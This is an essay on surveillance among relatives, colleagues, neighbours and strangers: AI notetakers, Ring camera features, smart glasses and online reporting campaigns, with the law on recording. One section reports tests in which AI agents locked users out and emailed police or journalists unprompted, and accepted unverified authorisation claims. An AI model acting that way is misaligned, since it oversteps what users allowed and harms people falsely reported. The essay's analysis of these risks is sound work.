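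Openly reading a nine-year-old's messages probably does little harm, because the child has few secrets and expects supervision. The same practice does much more harm at 16. Levy and Schneier cite concerns that constant monitoring deprives children of freedoms they need in order to develop, and of chances to build trust. A 16-year-old is also better at hiding things. She could reasonably agree to alerts about suicide but object to her parents reading transcripts. ChatGPT's parental controls stay much the same until a child turns 18 and then end completely, although most people mature gradually.

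A person with dementia becomes less able to consent to monitoring as the need for it grows. A location tracker can let a man who sometimes gets lost keep going out for walks, which he may value more than privacy. But a camera in his bedroom also records him being washed and dressed. When he can no longer decide, a relative usually decides for him, often the one who wants the camera. Families install many of these cameras in nursing homes because they fear abuse by staff, but Levy and Schneier point out that relatives commit most elder abuse.

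Relatives are also poor judges of what older people want. In one study, adult children consistently viewed cameras and location tracking more favourably than their mothers did, and typically thought they could persuade their mothers to accept them. It would be fairer to ask people early, as Trusted Contact does. A man who has just been diagnosed may be unable to say what he wants in a few years, leaving his daughter to guess, but he can still decide now which of his children may see his location and whether he would rather risk a fall than have a camera in the bedroom.

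## Colleagues, recorded meetings and office assistants

Relatives mostly monitor each other out of love, worry or jealousy. Colleagues can have the same motives, but many also have a financial one. When people share a bonus or profits, one person's carelessness costs the others money.

### Why a shared bonus encourages watching

Sharing profits gives each person little reason to work hard. If ten partners split everything equally, one who works late to earn the firm an extra $1,000 keeps only $100 of it, and would get the same $100 if another partner had done the work. As in the public-goods game, this tempts people to free ride. *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) analysed how peer pressure might overcome that temptation. Partners who share profits have a reason to care how hard the others work. They can make a lazy partner feel guilt, which can arise even when nobody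 is watching, or shame, which requires other people to find out.

Peer monitoring has a free-rider problem of its own. Suppose one member of a ten-person team keeps approving a supplier's inflated invoices without checking them, which will cost the team $1,000. Stopping the loss is worth $100 to each member. If finding the problem takes $150 worth of one member's time, nobody will look for it, even though the team would be $850 better off. If it takes $5 worth of time, any of them would look.

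An AI search of 60 hours of recorded meetings could plausibly cost $5. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain 540,000 words, or about 720,000 tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol could read them for $1.44, leaving $3.56 for a few minutes of a colleague's time. With $1,000 at stake, a $150 search is worthwhile only in teams of six or fewer, but a $5 search is worthwhile in any team of fewer than 200. Cheap tools could therefore extend mutual monitoring from small partnerships to large departments whose members barely know each other.

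Searching is also worthwhile only if the loss is visible in the record. If there is only a 4% chance that the transcripts contain evidence about the invoices, searching them is worth $4, so even the $5 search costs more than it is worth. Transcripts are good evidence of what people promised and who approved what, but they contain nothing about a driver who sleeps in the van all afternoon or a programmer who quietly fixes other people's mistakes. A team that monitors itself through transcripts may therefore favour people who talk well in meetings.

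A tool that lets everyone find a problem could make it less likely that anyone tells the manager, because each person would rather somebody else did it. Suppose nine colleagues know about the invoices. Each gains $100 if anyone reports the tenth colleague, but whoever reports loses $60 in goodwill. Someone who reports is $40 better off for certain, while someone who waits gains $100 if another colleague reports and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good if there is a 40% chance that at least one of the other eight will report. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all nine reason the same way, each reports with a chance of about 6%, and there is a 56% chance that nobody does. If only two colleagues knew, the chance that nobody reports would be 36%.

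People report colleagues partly out of calculation and partly because they resent doing more than their share. *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* (Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar, 2016) tested this with 264 students in groups of three workers and a manager. In each of ten rounds, workers chose an effort level from 1 to 8. Each unit of effort cost the worker 5 experimental dollars and earned the firm 25. Some workers received only a fixed wage, while others also got 12% of the profits. This share returned 3 dollars per unit of effort, so working hard still lost them money.

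Managers could fine workers but had little information about whom to fine. They saw a warning flag that appeared for the laziest workers 50% of the time and for the hardest-working 29% of the time. Workers saw exactly how much effort each colleague had made, and in some groups they could pay $5 to report a colleague to the manager.

| Average effort (1 to 8) | Workers couldn't report | Workers could report |
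|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Fixed wage and a share of profits | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Reporting had a lasting effect only when workers shared the profits. On a fixed wage, effort fell back towards the level in groups that couldn't report, and in the last five rounds reports were no longer closely related to who was slacking. Managers relied heavily on reports. In groups that allowed reporting, they fined about 23% of workers whom nobody had reported, 61% of those with one report and 91% of those with two.

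The managers in the experiment had good reason to believe the reports, because the workers knew the truth and the managers learned it after every round. In an office, a manager who receives a report based on a misread transcript may never discover the mistake. Mistakes did damage even in the laboratory, where unfair fines could make hard workers do much less. The students also had no way to take revenge because they couldn't tell who had reported them, whereas colleagues in a real team can often work out who did.

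### How a remark in a meeting becomes evidence

Most people who switch on an AI notetaker probably just want notes. In *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) tested a note-taking system with automotive engineers and surveyed them. The engineers said they spent about half their working time in meetings, and that only 39% of meetings produced minutes. They estimated that automatic, searchable minutes would let them cancel a fifth of their meetings, saving about 10% of their working time. A team that adopts a notetaker for these benefits can build up a detailed record of its members' remarks without anyone intending to monitor them.

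Suppose six colleagues hold a video call about a late product launch. Ravi leaves after half an hour. Helen and Carl stay on to chat, and Carl says, "Honestly, Ravi is the reason we're late."

Carl may have brought the notetaker himself without realising it. People who sign up for Otter, a popular notetaker, can link it to their calendar. Carleton College warns on its website that Otter then joins and transcribes the meetings it finds there, even for people who stopped using it long ago.

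Other people in a meeting may have had no say in whether it was recorded. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, commissioned by Kolmogorov Law. A third said an AI notetaker had been present in their meetings, and another 22% didn't know whether their meetings had been recorded. Of the 167 who knew of a notetaker, 35% said someone always asked their permission first, and 25% said nobody ever did. Because this group is small, both percentages could be off by about eight percentage points.

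A notetaker may keep the audio as well as the transcript and summary, and its users often don't know where or for how long. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* that some companies resell the data or train AI models on it. Privacy advocates told Bussewitz they also worry that companies are creating voiceprints, profiles that identify people by their voices, without consent. A voiceprint could attach Carl's name to his remark even if nobody said his name during the call.

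Gen Digital, a company that sells security software, says many tools keep transcribing until the last person leaves. If everyone has automatic sharing switched on, each participant receives details of the whole recording, including anything said after they left, according to a 2024 news story excerpted by the AI Incident Database. A human minute-taker would have stopped writing when the meeting ended, and would have hesitated to send people remarks made after they left.

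In the best-known case, the engineer Alex Bilzerian met with a venture-capital firm on Zoom, and Otter then emailed him a transcript that included hours of the investors' private conversation after he had left, according to Fortune (2024). Bilzerian said they had discussed their firm's strategic failures and "cooked metrics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The NZ Herald mentions a second case, in which the software designer Isaac Naor received an Otter transcript containing moments not meant for outsiders.

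Both cases date from 2024, but the problem has continued. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) describes employees who leave a call while their assistant keeps running, records the others' gossip and emails it to the whole team. Joe Lazzarotti, a lawyer who advises companies on such mishaps, told Stoller that they cause "some of the most excruciating problems". Arielle Patrick, a corporate adviser, told Fortune (2026) that clients had lost the legal confidentiality of meetings because a notetaker sent the notes to too many people. These accounts don't show how often such leaks happen. Lawyers and advisers mostly hear from companies where something has gone wrong, and Bilzerian's case became news because he posted about it.

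Even if Ravi never receives the transcript, Carl's remark can resurface. The full version of AutoMeet stores meeting summaries in a database, and a chatbot answers questions by retrieving the relevant summaries and showing its sources. Six months later, a manager who has never met Carl could ask such a system why the launch was late, and it could name Ravi as the cause. Carl was only grumbling at the end of a long call, and Ravi wasn't there to mention that Carl had sent him the specifications three weeks late.

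AutoMeet's design would give Ravi some protection. The software has instructions to leave out names, and Baeuerle and colleagues checked more than 20 summaries by hand and found no personal data. In the full system, someone would also correct each summary before it entered the database. But removing names may not help much if only one person was responsible for the specifications.

The transcripts were also poor. Errors ranged from 23 per 100 words for one clearly recorded speaker to 65 for a recording that mixed a presentation with discussion. The software transcribed "sintering", a way of fusing powder into a solid, as "centering". An engineer would spot that mistake at once, but might not notice "can't" transcribed as "can". Newer software probably does better.

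### Whether people speak less freely

Researchers have mostly studied candour in recorded meetings by asking people about it. Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, interviewed 50 American, Chinese and German employees about software that analyses and evaluates recorded meetings. They identified five tensions: employee versus manager control of the data, privacy versus transparency, learning versus evaluation, trust in AI versus trust in people, and more versus less psychological safety (the sense that one can speak up without suffering for it).

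Recording could increase psychological safety for some employees. A woman whose manager shouts at her in meetings, or presents her ideas as his own, may speak more freely if there is a record, though a colleague who wants to admit a mistake may speak less freely for the same reason. Interviews with 50 people are a good way to find out what employees worry about, but they can't establish how many hold back. Cardon and colleagues favour what they call a social contract approach, which encourages open discussion of how to use the tools and may give employees more control. Ostrom's farmers similarly helped to make the rules for their canals.

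The AutoMeet survey asked engineers whether they would agree to have their meetings recorded to produce minutes, provided the recording was then deleted and never used for anything else. On a scale from 1 for yes to 4 for no, the 41 replies averaged 1.59, and more than half were 1. When asked for reasons against recording, 12 engineers mentioned protecting personal or confidential data. Only four said that it inhibits open discussion and creative ideas, and four disliked that it preserves statements nobody meant to be permanent.

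Candour was therefore not these engineers' main worry, but they were asked about a fairly safe kind of recording. Many notetakers don't come with a promise to delete the audio. The engineers' meetings were also largely technical, and people probably have less to hide when discussing car parts than when discussing redundancies. Someone may also agree to a recording because refusing would look suspicious, then say very little.

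Respondents to the KEYT survey predicted what they would do if they discovered that a company had repeatedly recorded their calls or meetings without consent. About 29% said they would complain to the company, 29% would talk to a lawyer or join a class action, and 10% would stop attending. Only 14% would do nothing. People often do less than they predict. The article's emphasis on lawsuits also fits its sponsor's line of work. The survey does not show whether people spoke differently when they knew about a notetaker.

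Companies with something to sell offer more dramatic numbers. The consulting firm Korn Ferry says in *Are You Recording This?* that 84% of professionals filter their comments or talk differently around an AI recorder. It gives no source, and "talk differently" could include speaking more clearly so that the software transcribes the words correctly. Its anecdotes are more informative. A director at a board meeting asked to pause the recording before reading out a statement, and some job candidates ask interviewers not to record them. Peter McDermott of Korn Ferry says people are on guard because they are thinking about who will read the transcript.

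Read AI, which sells an AI meeting assistant, argues the opposite. Stoller reports that a study by the company and the organisational behaviour expert Rebecca Hinds found that in recorded meetings, junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers, and women participated 9% more than men. The company attributes this to recording, but the reported figures cover only recorded meetings, and supporting the claim would require a comparison with similar unrecorded ones. Even if recording does equalise speaking time, this could be because managers become more cautious. Junior staff could also talk for longer while avoiding anything that might get them into trouble.

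Recording may well have different effects in different workplaces. Harrison and Macchiarella (2026), in *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings*, offer plausible opinions about these differences but no measurements. They expect junior people in hierarchical cultures to speak less, because their words become permanent and traceable to them. They think people in more equal cultures may see the recording as a way to hold everyone to account, and more of them may join in. They also expect people working in a second language to worry more about having their mistakes preserved.

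There is much more evidence about monitoring by employers. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined results from studies of more than 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but they found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. The studies concern employers who track their staff, so they don't show how people react to a colleague's notetaker. A colleague usually can't fire anyone, which may make the recording less stressful. But people expect their boss to judge them, and may feel more hurt if a friend at work has been keeping transcripts.

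### Assistants that report without being asked

In all these cases, a person decides whether to report what the record contains, but an AI agent, a model that can use software as well as answer questions, might report it without anyone deciding to. If Carl's assistant can read his meeting notes and send email from his account, it could forward a remark to someone before he has read the notes.

Anthropic described this behaviour in May 2025 in a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 in invented scenarios where the user was doing something seriously wrong. The model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative". According to the passage Willison quotes, it would "frequently take very bold action" in these conditions, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails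 to journalists and the police.

The test conditions limit how much the result applies to ordinary offices. An assistant that can't send anything can't report anyone by itself, and few documents reveal wrongdoing as serious as in the tests. But companies do give agents access to email, and an employee who writes "use your initiative" probably just wants fewer questions about routine details such as formatting. According to the system card, as quoted by VentureBeat, such whistleblowing may be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the model has incomplete or misleading information. It advises users to be cautious with instructions of this kind.

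Information is incomplete in most offices. Suppose a finance team invents 20 fake suppliers for a training course on fraud, and someone saves the invoices in a shared folder. A new employee who found them would probably ask a colleague before calling the police. An AI assistant that sees only the folder might find invoices from fake suppliers with no explanation, because the team planned the course over lunch.

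The behaviour isn't limited to Anthropic's models. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that six of ten leading models reported users' conduct to someone else without being explicitly instructed to.

Developers look for surprising behaviour before they release a model. For Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), one AI model played the users and simulated the surroundings in about 4,100 test sessions, and another scored how the new model behaved. The scenarios don't occur at the same rates as in real use, so Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. An office can't use these scores to estimate how often its own assistant would report someone.

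The same tests found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. A colleague with a grudge might therefore get an assistant to search someone's files by claiming that the personnel department had approved the search.

Automatic reporting removes much of what deters people from reporting, because an assistant has no job or friends to lose and can write an email with almost no effort. Whether it reports therefore depends on how its developer trained it and what instructions it has. Automatic reporting could help an employee who has found a serious fraud but is too frightened to report it. But if the assistant sends the report from her account, her boss will probably still blame her. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether European whistleblower protections cover people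 who delegate the reporting to an AI agent.

Even very rare mistakes would affect what colleagues write. Suppose an assistant wrongly reports one harmless message in 10,000. Someone who writes 20 messages a day, 230 days a year, writes 4,600 a year and has a 37% chance of being falsely reported at least once. A team of ten writes 46,000, so there is a 99% chance that at least one member is falsely reported that year. The whole team will hear about it and start to wonder which of their messages could look bad.

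Employees are likely to become most careful about messages that ask whether something is wrong. For example, Dana, an accountant, suspects that her company counted two January sales in December. She writes to her colleague Sam, "Did we book these early to hit the target? That would be fraud." Sam knows that both deliveries went out on 30 December. If his assistant forwards her message to the auditors before he can answer, Dana will ask her next question in person. An employee who was moving sales between months would be unlikely to use the word "fraud" in an email.

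Automatic reporting could still make some wrongdoing harder. Two people can plan a fraud in a car park, but a scheme involving 30 people in four offices is difficult to run without writing anything down. But honest colleagues would also lose some of the benefits of writing things down. If Dana asks Sam in person and he turns out to be wrong about the delivery dates, she will have no proof that she raised the problem.

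## Neighbours, strangers and online communities

Colleagues and relatives usually know the people they monitor, but a camera on a front door mostly records strangers, such as couriers and passers-by. The householder knows nothing about them that might explain an odd-looking clip. Amazon's Ring, one of the best-known makers of doorbell cameras, also runs Neighbors, an in-app feed where people post clips and warnings for others nearby. Two of Ring's AI features, Search Party and Familiar Faces, became the subject of a public dispute in 2026.

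### How Ring's two features work

Search Party starts when someone posts a photo of a lost dog in the Ring app. AI software then looks for similar dogs in recordings from outdoor Ring cameras nearby, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*. If it finds one, the camera's owner gets an alert with the dog's picture and the footage, and can share the clip or ignore the alert. The search ends after a few hours unless the person who started it confirms they are still looking.

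Consumer Reports points out that Search Party is on by default and scans every available camera in the neighbourhood without asking permission each time. The software examines stored clips rather than live feeds, so it can't search cameras whose owners haven't enabled cloud storage, according to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*. Owners can turn Search Party off, but those who leave it on decide only whether to report what it finds, after the software has already interpreted their recordings.

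Amazon credits Search Party with reuniting more than one dog a day with its owner. Even two a day would be only about 700 a year, compared with more than a million reports of lost or found pets posted in the app last year. Some of those 700 dogs would have come home anyway. Still, the feature is free for dog owners, and its mistakes do little harm. Suppose nearby cameras hold 2,000 clips of dogs, five of which show the missing one. If the software finds four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 20 camera owners are shown the wrong dog, and only about one alert in six is correct. In a search for a burglar, the same error rate would flag about 20 clips of innocent people.

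Ring's Familiar Faces feature covers only one household's cameras and is off by default. Once the owner turns it on, the software analyses the face of anyone who comes close enough and saves it as a "New Face", according to Ring's *Familiar Faces*. The owner can then add a name, which changes later alerts from "Person at Front Door" to "Chris at Front Door". The owner can also filter the camera's history by person, for example to see every recorded visit by a daughter's boyfriend. Because the feature processes every visitor automatically, it counts as dataveillance.

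| | Search Party | Familiar Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | A particular lost dog | People who come close to the camera |
| Default setting | On | Off |
| Who starts it | Anyone who posts a lost dog | The owner of the Ring account |
| Cameras covered | Participating outdoor cameras nearby | One household's |
| Who sees a match | The camera's owner, who may share it | The household |

Ring's sharper cameras can recognise people up to three or four metres away. That range excludes most people across the road but includes couriers and anyone walking past a terraced house whose door opens onto the pavement. Helmets, sunglasses and poor light cause mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that face recognition has had higher error rates for some groups, especially dark-skinned women. Ring says it tests its models across demographic groups but that misidentification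 can still occur. A woman who gets an alert wrongly naming her husband's former girlfriend may be upset before she thinks to check the clip.

### Couriers at the door

Couriers have the most to lose from Familiar Faces, Ring's facial recognition feature. Ring deletes an unnamed face if the camera doesn't recognise it again within 30 days, but a courier who comes every week is never away that long. She can ask the owner to delete her profile, but the software will add her again as a New Face the next time she delivers there.

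She would also have to work out whom to ask. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). If one door in 20 had a camera with the feature switched on, a driver would pass seven or eight of them a day and could not tell them from ordinary cameras. The office of Senator Ed Markey, who had questioned Amazon about the feature, concluded that drivers might have to make requests at hundreds or thousands of homes.

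Ring advises owners to notify the people they save, and warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors. SmarterArticles objects that a householder can ask a babysitter for consent but not a courier who hasn't arrived yet. People who buy a camera to catch thieves may also end up using it to monitor couriers. According to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, Ring owners began complaining about drivers who left parcels in the wrong spot, and became much more aware of when their friends, spouses and children came and went.

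### The Super Bowl advertisement

On 8 February 2026, Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl, which nearly 125 million people watched. The advertisement showed a family finding its dog through a network of neighbours' cameras. Many viewers assumed that the same network could track people, and some Ring customers posted about destroying their doorbells, according to Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash*. Over the next week, nearly 50% of social media conversations about Ring were negative and 14% were positive. Those figures don't show what most customers thought, since people who are content with their doorbell rarely post about it.

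EFF argued that Ring could easily combine Familiar Faces with a neighbourhood search. It also objected to Ring's ties with the police, who for years could get footage from Ring without a warrant. Ring said it had ended this practice in 2024. Markey called the advertisement "mass surveillance". Four days after it aired, Ring cancelled a planned integration with Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate readers for police forces and others. The cancellation did not change Search Party. *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry* (Janjevic, 2026) reports that Ring said the integration would take more time and resources than expected, and that it had never sent Flock any customer videos.

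The following week, 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* quoted an email that Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, sent to all employees in October 2025. Siminoff wrote that Ring had introduced Search Party "first for finding dogs", and suggested that this kind of technology would help "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring replied that Siminoff had been describing the long-term potential of several technologies, and that the dog search doesn't process human biometrics or track people, according to Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026).

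The reply describes the current software and the email describes an ambition, so the two are compatible. Asked earlier about tracking people, a Ring spokesperson had said that its features were "not capable of that today" and that she knew of no plans to make them so. In written answers published by EFF, Ring (2025) also said it would be unable to list every camera that had detected a given face, even if the police compelled it to. Ring would therefore have to change how it stores and compares faces before it could search a neighbourhood for a person. But it already has software that recognises faces and a network that sends one household's search to many others, so the main obstacle is probably the company's own policy.

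Ring has kept both features. In early December 2026, its help page listed Familiar Faces as available in the United States and Canada, except in Illinois, Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon. Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces* also announces a British launch. Eastern Eye's *Amazon’s Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups* (2026) reported that the company said in September it would bring the Neighbors feed to Britain on 21 October, as a rival to local WhatsApp groups. *Ring launches new feature that helps neighbours share local alerts* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that the British version would include the dog search.

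A proposed class action in the United States accuses Ring of collecting visitors' facial data without their consent (Hale, 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*). Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras. By early November no court had found either company liable.

In August, Ring began introducing a new default form of encryption, under which it deletes its own copy of the keys to a video after 24 hours, according to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026). Until then, it can process the video for any feature active on the owner's account. The change should make it harder for an employee or a hacker to browse old footage, but it gives a courier little protection from Familiar Faces, which can analyse the courier's face as soon as they reach the door.

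### Who gets called suspicious

A neighbour who calls a stranger suspicious is judging who belongs in the street, usually from a few seconds of video. A man peering into parked cars may be a thief, or he may be looking for his own. In 2019, the news site Motherboard reviewed more than 100 posts on Ring's Neighbors app from the area around its Brooklyn office. Most of the people users had called suspicious were people of colour. The review covered one part of one city and didn't measure who walked past the cameras, so it can't show how much of the pattern was due to prejudice.

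This pattern predates the cameras. *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch* (2025) argues that white neighbourhoods in the United States expanded citizen patrols in the 1970s in reaction to the civil rights movement. Crime was also rising, which gave people another reason to join. But even residents who were worried about burglary may well have used race to decide whom to watch.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, faced complaints about racial profiling in Oakland, California. In 2016 it began asking users who mentioned race in a crime report to add other details, such as clothing. The company said this reduced posts with racial profiling by 75%. The result is encouraging, but Nextdoor measured it itself, and a user could still report the same innocent man by describing his clothing and leaving out his race.

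AI could make these judgements better or worse. Software that recognises a neighbour's son might prevent someone from posting about him as a prowler. If it fails to recognise him, the "New Face" label may make him seem more out of place than an unlabelled clip would.

### Crime and fear

Evidence that doorbell cameras prevent crime is weak. Ring used to say that burglaries had fallen by 55% in a Los Angeles neighbourhood after about a tenth of homes got its doorbells. In 2018, MIT Technology Review couldn't reproduce the figure from police data. Burglaries in a small area also vary so much from year to year that a large fall could be chance.

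A better source is a 2019 review by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, which combined 40 years of studies of security cameras. Crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The cameras worked best in car parks and had no clear effect on violent crime. Public authorities ran many of these systems, often with staff watching the screens, so a doorbell camera that its owner checks after work may deter fewer people.

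Footage can also help after a crime. Ring says that one customer's video led police to a key witness after a shooting at Brown University in December 2025. Such cases don't show how often cameras help. When NBC News asked 40 police agencies in 2020 about their partnerships with Ring, 13 said the footage had led to no arrests, 13 could confirm at least some, and most of the others didn't know.

Alerts may make people more afraid even if crime stays the same. Citizen, an app that notifies people of nearby emergencies, has access to far more incidents than anyone would hear about from neighbours. In 2023, Ishita Chordia and colleagues published a case study of its use in Atlanta, based on interviews with users and an analysis of the app's design. They concluded that Citizen heightened users' anxiety about safety while promoting paid features that offered protection. Those features gave Citizen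 a commercial reason not to calm users down. However, the interviews can't show how much of the anxiety the app caused, because anxious people are more likely to install it.

During a Los Angeles wildfire in May 2021, Citizen broadcast the name and photo of a man it wrongly suspected of arson, and offered $30,000 for information leading to his arrest. A reward that large gives people a reason to report almost anyone who resembles the photo, and the people who received it had no way to check the accusation. Citizen's staff made this mistake without using face recognition.

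None of this research measures well how cameras affect trust between neighbours. In the 1990s, Robert Sampson and colleagues found less violence in Chicago neighbourhoods where residents trusted one another and were willing to step in when something was wrong. A shared feed could help neighbours organise, or it could let them avoid stepping in, for example by posting a clip of teenagers fighting instead of going outside.

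### Smart glasses and bystanders

People can see a doorbell camera and cross the road to avoid it, but smart glasses look much like ordinary ones, and the wearer can film without holding up a phone. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, compared with two million in 2023 and 2024 together. If one person in 200 wore such glasses, a train carriage with 60 passengers would have a 26% chance of containing at least one pair.

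Meta's glasses have a small white light that comes on during recording. Irish and Italian regulators questioned in 2021 whether people would notice it. In October 2025, 404 Media found a hobbyist who disabled the light for $60. Even when the light works, a bystander has to know what it means and see it in time to object.

Software can identify strangers who have been filmed. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from a pair of Meta's glasses to a computer that picked out strangers' faces. A commercial face-search engine found other photos of those people online, and a language model inferred their names from the pages where the photos appeared. The students' software then looked up addresses and phone numbers in people-search databases. They did not release the code. Anyone who knew a person's name could already find their address, but the AI automated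 the slowest step, connecting a face to a name.

In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to the glasses themselves. Wearers would then no longer need most of the technical skill the students needed. Many blind people already use the glasses to get descriptions of their surroundings, and face recognition could help them know which friend has entered the room. It would also let a man who saw a woman on a train look her up before she got off.

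Much of the 2026 backlash concerned harms that don't depend on face recognition. In January, the BBC reported that men were using smart glasses to film women they approached in public, then posting the videos online. One woman received a flood of calls and messages because her phone number was visible. In February, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya who labelled footage for Meta's AI had seen people undressing and using the toilet. The glasses made secret filming easier, but the men chose to post the videos, and human contractors watched the footage.

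Some venues responded by banning smart glasses. MSC Cruises prohibits them in the public areas of its ships, and Philadelphia's courts banned them from their buildings in March. A judge in Los Angeles ordered people to take off AI glasses during a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified. Courts can enforce such rules because they already search people at the door. A pub would have to rely on its staff to spot the camera, and would have to decide what to do when a customer's smart glasses have prescription lenses that the customer needs to see.

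### When a crowd receives the report

Someone who films a stranger or copies a stranger's post can send the video or post to thousands of people, some of whom will know where the stranger works. On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Within days, activists were collecting posts that celebrated or made light of the killing, along with the names and employers of the people who wrote them. The operators of one website that compiled these posts said they had received tens of thousands of submissions. Vice President JD Vance, while hosting Kirk's show, urged listeners to call the employers of people they saw celebrating.

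By November 2025, Reuters had counted more than 600 Americans whom employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined over comments about the killing. The true number is probably higher, since many employers discipline people without announcing it. But the count doesn't show how many of them lost their jobs because strangers had reported them, and some employers would have seen the posts anyway.

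A campaign like this removes much of what discourages people from reporting. The nine colleagues who knew about the inflated invoices each hoped somebody else would tell the manager and lose goodwill for it. A stranger who phones a school about a teacher's post loses no friends there and may gain approval from other campaigners. Each call takes a few minutes, and hundreds of them can disrupt the school's work until it acts. If every caller saw the same screenshot, the calls together provide no more evidence than one, though they may seem like hundreds of separate complaints.

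Screenshots can also hide context. Darren Michael, a theatre professor at Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, shared an old headline about Kirk's view that some gun deaths were worth it to keep the right to bear arms. The university fired him, then reinstated him and paid him $500,000. Larry Bushart, a retired police officer in the same state, posted a picture of Donald Trump with a remark Trump had made after a shooting at Perry High School in Iowa. The local sheriff said people had read it as a threat to a school in Perry County, Tennessee. Bushart spent 37 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charge.

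People seem to have done most of this by hand. Many of the posts were public and under real names, so campaigners could find an employer by reading a profile or searching LinkedIn. They took screenshots, filled in forms and made phone calls. AI had a clearer role in the search for the gunman. Internet users ran the FBI's blurry photos of him through image software, which invented sharper faces that might have belonged to someone else.

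AI would make a bigger difference in a campaign against people who are harder to find. Campaigners could use GPT-6 Luna to read 10,000 posts of 50 words each for about seven cents, then use an agent like Lermen and colleagues' to try to name the pseudonymous writers. One name in ten was wrong in that team's main experiment. At that rate, if campaigners published 1,000 names, strangers would call the employers of about 100 people who had not written the posts.

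## Legal limits on recording, identifying and reporting other people

If campaigners wrongly name someone to an employer, that person may be able to sue them for defamation. Privacy law would probably help less, because legislators wrote most of it with governments and companies in mind. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by a flatmate, and California's main consumer privacy law covers only businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader. Anyone it covers must have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people their data is being used, and give them copies on request. The GDPR exempts private life because these duties would be a burden on, for example, someone writing about a friend in a diary.

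The exemption was easier to defend when private individuals could do little with what they knew about each other. A flatmate with an AI assistant can now search a year of messages as thoroughly as a company could. But it would be hard to write a law that forbids this search without also forbidding her to reread her own messages, which she has a right to do.

### Consent to recording

Wiretap laws do apply to individuals. US federal law requires only one participant's consent, so anyone in a conversation can record it. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent, at least when the conversation is confidential. Ruth could secretly record her calls with Omar if their café were in New York, but in California she would need his consent. These laws don't stop the flatmate's search, because the others sent her the messages, so she didn't intercept them.

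Federal law lets a person record a conversation they take part in, unless they do it for a criminal or tortious purpose (a tort is a wrong that people can sue over). In the federal appeals court that covers California, that purpose must go beyond the recording itself, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). Ruth could therefore record a conversation with Omar to check an order, but not to blackmail him.

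An AI notetaker complicates the law on recording because the company that provides it also receives the conversation. In the best-known case, several people are suing Otter in a federal court in California, accusing it of recording them without consent and using their words to train its AI. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account and was recorded on a call by somebody else's notetaker. Otter argues that it merely works for the customer who invites its notetaker.

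On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretap claims against Otter.ai proceed, along with claims about voiceprints under Illinois law (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims. Invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. The other plaintiffs had said only that their calls were "sensitive".

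Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) correctly reports that Lee found the allegations plausible. The law firm Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the decision by describing it as a ruling that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Otter could still win.

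Legal limits on the software depend largely on whether a court treats it as a participant's tool, like a tape recorder, or as a third party to the conversation. California courts disagree about whether the company providing the software must actually use the conversation for its own purposes to count as a third party, or only be capable of doing so (Holland & Knight, 2026). In a case about software that takes phone orders for Domino's, a judge chose the capability test, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).

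Both tests concern what the company does with a recording, which may not be what worries a colleague. Otter would have a much better defence if it kept nothing for itself, but Carl's remark about Ravi could still end up in Ravi's inbox. A colleague who used the notetaker during the call would usually not have broken federal law, but in California that colleague could be liable too.

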